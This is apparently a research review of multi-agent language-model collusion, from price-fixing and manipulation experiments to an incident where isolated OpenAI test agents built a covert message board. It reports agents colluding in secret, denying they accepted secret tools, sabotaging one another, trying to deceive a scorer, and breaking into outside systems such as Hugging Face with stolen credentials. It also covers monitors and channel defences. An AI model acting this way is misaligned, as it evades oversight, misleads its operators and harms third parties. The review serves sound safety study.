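The evidence is stronger for one model, GPT-4.1-mini. Nakamura and colleagues extended its test from 10 to 50 seeds and found that coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, and they call the result exploratory. If the 50 seeds include the original 10, as the description suggests, the estimate is probably somewhat too high.

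The most important limitation is that the private channel also gives two agents an additional way to exchange information, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this effect from the effect of secrecy. Two teammates who can talk more may choose better tickets for themselves without wanting to hide anything. One way to separate the effects would be to give the pair an extra channel that everyone else can read. If their advantage rose just as much, secrecy would not be the cause.

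### Coalitions that follow orders

The remaining experiments mostly use agents that are instructed to collude, so they measure how much damage a coalition can do and provide little evidence of how often one forms. Some coalitions did very little. Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for agents that plan collusion in their messages but mostly don't act on it, as happened with Kimi-K2, an openly available model. Letting the colluders choose first, before other agents could take the good tickets, made no significant difference, so the colluders were passing up better options that were available to them.

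In teams of six Kimi-K2 agents with two colluders, a plain request to maximise the coalition's reward raised its advantage more than prompts that encouraged deception and manipulation.

A coalition's power depended heavily on its members' roles. In the hospital task, most agents run a single department, such as radiology or surgery, and one agent, the resource provisioner, distributes supplies they all need. Nakamura and colleagues compared coalitions that included the provisioner with coalitions of departments only. Covert coalitions with the provisioner kept their own regret between 0.02 and 0.08 (0 means no regret), compared with 0.20 to 0.32 for covert coalitions of departments. The team's overall regret stayed at the level of harmless runs, so an operator who watched only total performance would not have noticed the collusion. When told to damage the team whatever the consequences, coalitions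 with the provisioner raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30. The prompts for these experiments had been tuned by hand over several rounds, so the figures apply more to a determined attacker than to ordinary agents.

Coalitions can also try to talk others into bad choices. Nakamura and colleagues tested three tactics in the ticket task: presenting a poor choice as helpful (misdirection), claiming to be in charge (authority), and offering a supposed favour in return (reciprocity). They tried each tactic with three models on three topologies and compared the coalition's regret with that of a coalition using none. In the following figures, which summarise their results, lower regret means the coalition did better.

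| Tactic | Lowered the coalition's regret | Average regret | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.09 | – |
| Misdirection | 5 of 9 cases | 4.58 | 1.40 times |
| Authority | 5 of 9 cases | 4.84 | 2.65 times |
| Reciprocity | 3 of 9 cases | 5.71 | 2.77 times |

Nakamura and colleagues call misdirection the most consistently effective tactic. It worked in no more cases than the authority tactic did, but it backfired less badly. The other tactics sometimes failed because both colluders collided over the same attractive ticket. With only five random seeds per case, these differences are suggestive at best.

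### False claims and cross-checking

The topology experiment ran the meeting task with GPT-4.1-mini agents on several topologies, including a complete graph, a star, a chain and three kinds of random graph. Adversarial agents spread a false claim that a participant was away all week. When all adversaries repeated the same claim about one victim, belief in it rose roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries on most topologies. The team's total score fell less, because a wrong belief about one person's calendar affects only some meetings.

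When each adversary instead lied about a different victim, the total score fell further but fewer agents believed the claims. Belief often stayed low in the complete graph and the star, where any two agents are at most two steps apart. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to agents cross-checking claims against what nearby agents know. Repetition seems to weaken that protection, since an agent that checks with its neighbours may hear the same lie from several of them. In a separate comparison, the complete graph also made teams less prone to collude unprompted over a private channel.

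Two countermeasures worked well in the conditions Nakamura and colleagues tested. In one, a monitor model read the private channel and posted any coalition planning on the public board. Across 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4-mini agents instructed to collude, this cut coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 ($p = 0.014$). But the monitor is instructed to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, even if it harms no one else, so it would also flag teammates who are only trying to avoid duplicate work. Nakamura and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate.

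The other countermeasure put an unalterable record of the victim's true availability into every agent's context. Acceptance of the false claim fell from 8 of 40 cases to none, although the adversaries sent about as many false messages as before. This works for claims that someone can record in advance where the attacker cannot change them. Many claims agents exchange, such as opinions about whether code is safe, have no such record.

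All these results have other limits. Most teams consisted of copies of one model, the tasks lasted a single step, and the auditor knew which agents were in the coalition, which a real operator usually would not know.

### When agents can choose to collude

Nakamura and colleagues turned on the private channel for their agents, whereas *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) lets agents choose whether to accept one. These agents are opponents in four-player games, so accepting the channel does not betray a shared goal, but it gives two players a hidden advantage over the others.

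An agent is offered either a private channel to a partner of its choice or a strategic hint that only the two partners see, such as advice never to challenge each other. The standard offer states that the tool is secret and unfair to other players. The agent can refuse without penalty, and the tool activates only if the chosen partner also agrees.

Ten of the 12 models in the main test accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, refused every offer. One model's refusal can also stop another from forming an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a private channel, but only 30% of those offers led to an active alliance, because it often chose Claude as its partner and Claude declined.

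The tools stayed the same throughout, so wording changed the results far more than the capability offered did. The table gives acceptance rates first for the private channel, then for the hint.

| Wording of the offer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfair | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Same, without the unfairness label | 0%, 0% | 0%, 86% | 100%, 100% |
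| Neutral | 100%, 49% | 58%, 90% | 100%, 100% |
| With ethical concerns | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The neutral wording still describes access as private and exclusive, but it omits the unfairness label and the language about fighting other players. With this wording, both models that had refused often accepted. They accepted harmless tools that were open to all players in at most 37% of cases, so they did not agree to everything described in neutral language. They may have declined the harmless tools because those tools gave them no advantage.

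The goal in the prompt also affected some models. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hint only 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's rates fell to 68% for the channel and 24% for the hint. All eight open-weight models behaved as before.

Accepting a neutral offer may not count as misconduct, since an agent in a competitive game might reasonably take an optional tool to be part of the rules. Zeng and Rudzicz reply that an attacker who supplies a collusive tool has no reason to call it unfair, so a safe agent would have to recognise the harm for itself. At the least, a model's refusal of an openly unfair offer is weak evidence that it will refuse the same offer when it sounds ordinary.

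Newer models show the same dependence on wording. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 all accepted every neutral offer of a private channel when the prompt did not mention an observer. Sonnet 5 refused both tools when the prompt mentioned an external evaluator, even one that could not see its decision. When Zeng and Rudzicz asked agents that had accepted a secret tool whether they had done so, the agents denied it in 72 of 456 cases. Almost all of these denials came when the observer could see only the agent's own report. Sonnet 5 denied it in every such case, but it also usually denied having accepted fair tools, so its denials are not specific to collusion. An auditor should check system records before relying on an agent's account.

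Four small open-weight models also continued the games with the tools. In Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, players with a private channel challenged 31% of the time instead of 98%, and their scores rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About three quarters of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner. In Cleanup, where players gather apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean, the colluders did not score significantly more than before, but the other two players' average score fell from 5.5 to 0.3. These agents carried out their plans, unlike Kimi-K2 in the ticket task. The models and incentives differ too much to say why, but in Liar's Bar a promise not to challenge is easy to keep and has an immediate benefit.

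### Price agreements and sabotage at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments with groups of its Claude models. *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (Knudsen, 2026), on the Norwegian news site Digi.no, summarized the results as price cooperation and sabotage. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes these as two separate experiments, and only the one on prices concerns collusion.

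In the pricing experiment, three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs competed to sell goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private back-channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Anthropic also reports that agents without a direct channel colluded through a public listings board by matching one another's prices to the penny. This claim is harder to assess because Anthropic gives neither the price levels nor the number of runs. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under perfect competition, so matching prices are evidence of collusion only if they stay above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for tacit collusion because they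 compared prices with both competitive and monopoly levels.

The sabotage arose from conflict when Anthropic had three copies of one model rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. Over four hours, the agents came to treat the others' work as deliberate obstruction. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out.

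In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents reached a truce by agreeing to a performance contest between the languages, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour it. The truce was clearly better than continued sabotage, but the agents had made a decision that their users should have made. In many other episodes, the agents asked a human to step in.

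Agents that shared a goal and a common forum often coordinated too little. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game together. Groups of Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 code changes and groups of Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options when the decisive facts were split among the members. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

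The agents also behaved very similarly. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other (defecting) but both lose if both defect, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, even though they could communicate.

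## How can coordination be told from agents that merely behave alike?

Copies of one model can make identical choices without influencing one another, as Anthropic's agents did when they named their code branches. Agreement alone is therefore not evidence of coordination.

Similar behavior can cause harm even without coordination. Suppose ten agents share a server that can handle five at a time. If each agent tosses its own coin to decide whether to connect, the server is overloaded in about 38% of rounds, and all ten connect about once in a thousand rounds. If all ten instead apply the same rule to the same record of past rounds, either everyone connects or nobody does, so their choices are perfectly correlated even though they have sent each other nothing. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) attributes overload in problems of this kind to similar deterministic reasoning over a shared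 history.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often participants agree without communicating. They asked 16 language models and a group of people to name, for example, a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants were rewarded for any valid answer, some for matching an unseen partner, and some for differing from one. Even when any valid answer was rewarded, two copies of the same model agreed more often than two people did, and this held for every model. When matching was rewarded, copies agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. When differing was rewarded, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Agents may therefore match even when they are rewarded for differing. An auditor needs to know how often isolated copies would agree before treating agreement within a team as evidence of coordination.

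### Redundancy and synergy

Information theory offers a way to describe what a group's behaviour contains beyond similarity. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two agents' actions and $Y$ is an outcome, partial information decomposition splits what the actions reveal about the outcome into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

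Redundancy (Red) is information that either agent's action provides on its own. Unique information (Un) comes from only one agent's action, and synergy (Syn) comes only from both actions together.

Suppose Logic and Security each send a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. In the first case, Security always sends the same bit as Logic, and the outcome is that bit. In the second case, the two bits are independent, and the outcome is their parity, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Someone who sees only Logic's bit in the second case has even odds of guessing the outcome, but someone who sees both bits knows it.

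| | Logic's bit alone | Security's bit alone | Both bits | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Parity of independent bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Most real cases are less clear-cut. The decomposition has four unknown terms, but the data supply only three equations (one for each agent alone and one for both together), so researchers have to define one term separately. They often define redundancy as the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that there are several competing definitions and that none is best for all data. They also point out that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can provide only redundant information.

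Synergy does not prove coordination. In the parity example, the synergy would still be 1 bit if Logic and Security were tossing coins in separate rooms, because it comes from how the outcome is defined. A useful test has to look at how the agents' behaviour develops over time and compare it with that of agents that do not adapt to one another.

### The guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) builds such a test around a game in which identical behaviour usually fails. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents do not see one another's guesses or know how many others are playing.

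If the target is 137 and all ten agents search by halving the remaining range, their guesses add up to 250, 120, 180, 150, 130 and then 140. They can never reach 137, because ten equal whole numbers add up to a multiple of ten. To succeed, the agents have to guess different numbers, for instance seven guessing 14 and three guessing 13.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended the halving strategy. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt, which Riedl calls ToM ("theory of mind"), added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

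To measure synergy, Riedl tested whether two agents' current guesses together predict their next guesses better than either does alone. Such estimates tend to be too high for short records, and agents can seem coordinated only because they all react to the same feedback. Riedl therefore compared the results with several controls. One swapped guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any stable roles but keeps the group's total. Another rearranged blocks of rounds to disrupt the timing. A further control used simple programs that each follow the halving strategy and never adapt to one another, to help rule out coincidental similarity.

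With guesses sorted into two categories, high and low, 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of ToM groups had significant synergy. When Riedl repeated the analysis with three categories, the result depended on the choice of control. After he removed each agent's linear trend, the plain and persona groups still had significant synergy and the ToM groups did not ($p = 0.991$). After he instead removed the pattern produced by the halving programs, only the ToM groups had significant synergy ($p = 0.025$).

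Riedl considers the comparison with the halving programs the stricter test, and it is more relevant here. But a $p$-value of 0.025 in one of three conditions is modest evidence, especially when another reasonable control gives the opposite ranking. A separate measure supports the ToM result more strongly. In the ToM groups, but not in the others, the guesses of three agents together helped predict how far off the group's next total would be ($p = 3.5 \times 10^{-14}$). Three agents' guesses predicted hardly more than those of the best pair, so the agents were mostly aligning redundantly on the shared target.

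Synergy and redundancy predicted success only through their interaction (0.24, $p = 0.014$), which Riedl expresses as each increasing the benefit of the other by 27%. This makes sense because agents in the game have to aim for the same total but contribute different amounts to it. The causal evidence is weaker, because Riedl's estimate of how much the ToM prompt improved performance by raising synergy narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.053$). The study also covers only one task, although three other large models gave similar results. The small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept oscillating between totals that were too high and too low.

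Even a perfect measure of synergy would not reveal intent or harm. Riedl describes synergy as a property of how parts relate to a whole, which does not imply sophisticated thought. Three reviewers who divide up a checklist could have as much synergy as three sellers who divide up a market. The measure would also miss some collusion. If two sellers charge the monopoly price in every period, their prices carry no information because they never vary, so redundancy and synergy are both zero.

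### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

Redundancy does not prove that agents acted independently, either. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reports on agents that converged on the same arbitrary choice because they followed one another. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia published the research in *Science Advances* as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. The details below come from the April 2025 version of their preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024).

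Half of the agents start with one option and half with the other. At each step, the program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents' current choices, and asks it to choose an option. The agent has no memory of earlier steps, and nothing in the prompt instructs it to agree with anyone. The options have meaningless names such as "k" and "z", which the program randomly swaps between steps. Copies of one model may share a preference for a particular letter, but the swapping prevents that preference from consistently favoring one option, so the agents have to reach agreement by responding to the list.

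Let $m$ be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option closely follows

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\right]$$

where $\beta$ is the majority force, or how strongly the agent follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet that align with one another. Suppose 60% of the agents support the first option, so $m = 0.2$. If $\beta = 2$, the next agent chooses that option with probability 0.69, so the majority tends to grow. If $\beta = 0.5$, the probability is only 0.55, and the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is $\beta = 1$.

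Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force, and the requirement rises with group size. Even when all the others agree, an agent still chooses the opposite option with probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of $N$ agents then has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any time. That number falls to one when

$$\beta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from a fuller model of the fluctuations. They also found that for most models $\beta$ falls as the group grows. The limit on group size is where the falling majority force meets the rising threshold. Beyond it, the expected time to reach agreement grows exponentially.

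The estimated limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the majority force was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested, so its limit is unknown. The timing result for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run. The limits may not apply to newer models or sparser topologies, because all of these models date from 2024 or earlier and every agent could see every other agent's choice.

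In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo says that following the majority is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". The agents had no task to divide and nothing to gain from agreeing. They influenced one another, so they did more than behave alike, but this is far from a plan to collude.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) separated influence from shared preference by comparing groups with isolated agents. The agents met in random pairs, chose one of two words, and scored points if they matched. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. With the words "straight" and "gay", a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory of earlier encounters favoured "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The agents' shared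 preference was for "straight", so it cannot explain the groups' choice. The comparison is less informative when a group settles on the word that isolated agents already favour.

System logs can provide more direct evidence. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents access to a data store, described as for their own convenience, without telling them that other agents existed. When a listing showed an agent an entry written by another agent, it read another agent's entry in 213 of 215 runs, and in 280 of 286 runs with a second implementation. Logs of such reads show that information passed between agents, so an operator does not have to infer this from similar answers, but they do not show how much the information changed what the agents did.

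### High prices with and without a threat

In a market, sellers can influence one another without colluding, since any competitor reacts to a rival's price. The threat of punishment distinguishes tacit collusion from this ordinary competition. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tested for such a threat in a simulated power market. Their agents learn to bid through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and do not use language models.

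Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained agents to bid as four generators supplying seven locations connected by power lines. The market operator chooses the cheapest combination of bids that the lines can carry, and each location gets its own price. After each round, an agent sees its own output and profit and all the prices, but not its rivals' bids. The study used 18 versions of this market, which differed in demand, in how much the generators' costs varied, and in whether the lines had limited capacity. In the three versions selected for closer study, prices were above the level that would result if every generator bid its true cost.

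Limited transmission capacity can produce such prices without any coordination. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts and its lines can bring in only 70. The town must buy the other 30 from the local generator at whatever price it charges, so the generator can bid high however hard its rivals compete. Economists call this market power. In the simulations, markups were generally modest when the lines had ample capacity and much higher when capacity was limited.

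To tell market power from tacit collusion, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou ran three tests after training. First, they forced one generator to bid for maximum immediate profit and watched whether its rivals lowered their bids to punish it and later raised them again. Next, they retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit, which should make collusion harder to learn. Finally, starting from the learned bids, they repeatedly let each generator in turn switch to the bid with the highest immediate profit. If the learned bids were collusive, the first generators to switch should gain at first but end up earning less than before.

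| Market (all with limited lines) | After a forced deviation | With short-sighted agents | With repeated best responses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | All three rivals cut their bids, then recovered | Punishment disappeared | Early gains, then generally lower profits | Consistent with collusion |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of three rivals cut their bids strongly | Punishment disappeared | Early gains, then lower profits for all | Consistent with collusion |
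| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear punishment; the deviating generator kept its gain | No punishment to remove | No such pattern | Market power |

In the two low-demand markets, when a generator tried to take more profit, the others' response made the attempt unprofitable. In the medium-demand market, the attempt was profitable. High bids there do not seem to depend on the threat of such a response, and the limited lines are a more plausible explanation.

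Forcing an agent to deviate is the most informative of these tests because it shows directly how rivals respond. Fish and colleagues could only estimate punishment from the price changes their agents happened to make.

The test with short-sighted agents is less convincing. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou expected it to lower prices and profits, but bids did not fall consistently in any of the three markets. They count the test as evidence of collusion in the low-demand markets because the punishment disappeared, but this would probably have happened anyway, since agents with almost no memory can hardly punish a past deviation. The persistently high bids suggest that market power also supported prices in the two markets labelled "consistent with collusion", as Seredyński and Tsaousoglou acknowledge.

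The training method may also have made coordination easier than it would be for independent firms. During training, the part of the program that evaluated the agents' bids could use information from the whole market, which real competitors would not share. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou also chose the three markets partly because they seemed suspicious, so two positive results out of three do not show how common tacit collusion would be.

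## What happened when isolated OpenAI agents found ways to communicate?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. In five days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

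The agents' instructions contained no collusive goal, so their collusion was unprompted. They also built the channel themselves, whereas *Colosseum* supplied one. Because the agents' messages and written reasoning survive, investigators did not have to infer coordination from similar choices.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the incident from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared on the same day, August 26, along with a longer technical report.

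### From a note to a message board

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. It could install software from Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI hosted for its agents. All the agents used the same copy of Artifactory, which does not keep its users' activity separate. The agents' intended adjacency matrix contained only zeros, but the repository linked them all, much as a shared folder would.

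The first note dates from May 12. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a request in Artifactory in case another agent had the file. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to write their own. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the repository, so they did not have to break in.

Well before the attack, OpenAI staff saw signs that agents were communicating. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced it to a test in which agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy agent activity then took the repository down on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the messages, and restricted what agents could do there. OpenAI says the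 leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or how much the messages mattered. They addressed the break-in they knew about, but agents could still leave text where other agents would see it.

Tests resumed on July 7, and by the following afternoon agents were communicating again. The main board started that evening, when an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 found that it could create folders in the repository whose names other agents could read. It had concluded that its task was impossible, so it created a folder whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

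### A check that did not exist

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a specified security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Its developers estimate that the specified flaw cannot be used this way in 30–40% of the programs.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to compute the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it already had, so several days of collective work did not improve the agents' scores.

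The agents had trouble noticing this mistake because an agent stops running once it submits its answer. The board spread discoveries quickly, but it also gave hundreds of agents the same false belief about the scorer.

While trying to deceive or learn about this scorer, agents broke into systems belonging to OpenAI, Hugging Face and a customer of the cloud company Modal. At least 96 of the transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified in small-scale tests.

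### Who gave work to whom

Every agent that found the board could read everything on it, so access resembled a complete graph. Most messages shared information. Wijk and colleagues sorted messages by the standard openings that the agents had adopted. The shares below cover July 7 to July 13 and leave out files and entries they could not classify.

| Kind of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
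| Information or ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as plans and holds | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The table understates how much agents directed one another. One assignment quoted in the investigation begins with the prefix used for replies, so this method would count it as information rather than as an instruction.

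The most important early coordinator, which called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted part of the name), arrived about ten hours after the board began. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger remaining budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over the research. PHASEONE[big] looked for ways to delegate the work and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

During its active periods, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and fell to about 5% by July 11, as other coordinators became more active. Its influence extended beyond the agents it assigned work to directly, because agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample was small, the true proportion could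 plausibly be from 17% to 48%.

PHASEONE[big] was a hub for assignments, but a much weaker one than Lead in the star of five reviewers. Other agents sent about nine in ten assignments, and none of them needed PHASEONE[big] to relay a message. An agent called JAN183411 and several others, not including PHASEONE[big], were the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. They divided the work into what the agents called "lanes".

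### Recruiters and volunteers

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. PHASEONE[big] often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run these experiments. Many of the agents it approached had already seen their flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it, so recruiters could argue that these agents had little to lose.

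One agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its commitment, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others, and the first agent appears to have gone ahead. An agent with a very large remaining budget also gave in after others urged it to sacrifice its run. But one agent that had proposed a type of risky experiment withdrew from it minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

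Wijk and colleagues believe these volunteers helped the group reach milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. An agent cannot use what it learns from finishing its run, but the others can if it has arranged to send them the result. The agents never found a general way past the scorer during the period under investigation, and Wijk and colleagues find it difficult to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

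### HOLD, VETO and signed messages

The agents developed rules for sharing equipment and avoiding duplicate work. They used "owner" for the agent responsible for a resource or project, HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to tell them to proceed, and VETO to block a proposal.

These rules sometimes worked. One agent asked on the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the idea. In another case, the agent that owned a job stopped responding. A teammate announced a countdown, received no objection and took over the job, and the original agent accepted this when it returned.

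At other times the rules did little to restrain the agents. One agent with a riskier proposal allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent kept blocking a shared queue and ignored requests to pause. The rules could also push a reluctant agent to act. One agent recognised that its plan would be unauthorised and paused until another posted GO with a six-minute deadline.

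Until July 13, anyone on the board could post under any name. That morning, an agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted response. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically so readers could check whether later messages came from whoever had first claimed a name. At least 19 agents published keys by the end of the day, and together they sent 429 signed messages. Signatures did not show whether a sender was entitled to give orders, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

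The board's mailboxes are evidence of both similar behaviour and influence between agents. Two agents thought of a personal mailbox about five hours apart, apparently independently. Nobody ever wrote to the first mailbox, but other agents adopted the second agent's version. In the transcripts, one agent inspected a mailbox of this kind and then copied the convention.

### Why most of the board joined the attack

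Attacking Hugging Face was one of several projects until early on July 11, when agents confirmed that they had found a way in. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. This share is based on 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, and some of them may have participated only briefly.

To find out why participants joined, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 that joined in the busiest hour. The reasons fall into overlapping categories.

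| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

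If these labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they already had the goal of learning how the scorer worked and learned of a new opportunity from the board, not because a coordinator told them to. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels in detail.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did.

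One agent justified continuing on the grounds that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. We cannot tell whether it would have acted differently alone, because the incident had no control group. In a later experiment by AE Studio, agents leaked access tokens in 15% of trials with a swarm and 2% of trials on ordinary forums. This is some evidence that the setting matters, but results differed greatly between models, so the averages may not apply to any particular one.

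### What made it possible

Impossible tasks are the best-supported cause. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. According to OpenAI, these made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Unsolved tasks are not necessarily impossible, and the difference may be partly because agents worked longer on them and had more time to find the board.

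Some agents could run for days, which also contributed to the incident. OpenAI says that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort were the main drivers. They rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Because OpenAI launched many agents at once, an agent that looked for help was likely to find others also looking for help.

The agents then came into contact through Artifactory, a package repository. ExploitGym made this more likely, since an agent studying a flaw in a program has an obvious reason to look there for other versions of it.

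The role of training is less certain. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to others and communicate with them through an approved tool. It also found rare cases in training where agents without this tool communicated through side channels, and it believes that they were generalising from the multi-agent training. Severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common over a training run that contributed to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. (The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.)

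That model had also been in training while the first message board existed. Its agents may have learned to look for help in a shared repository, and erasing the old messages would not have removed that habit. A new board appeared within a day or so of the restart, which fits this explanation, but agents could also have rediscovered the method on their own. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training to collaborate might explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers. OpenAI had excluded that question from their investigation.

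These causes probably worked together, and no one has tested them separately. Repeating the test with solvable tasks, or with a model that had received no multi-agent training, would show whether a board still formed.

### Why the activity fell

The attack lost momentum before anyone shut it down. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. All eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these runs, because agents had not mentioned that many budgets were about to run out together. They do not know what the process was.

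The remaining agents had also found little at Hugging Face to help them with the scorer. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

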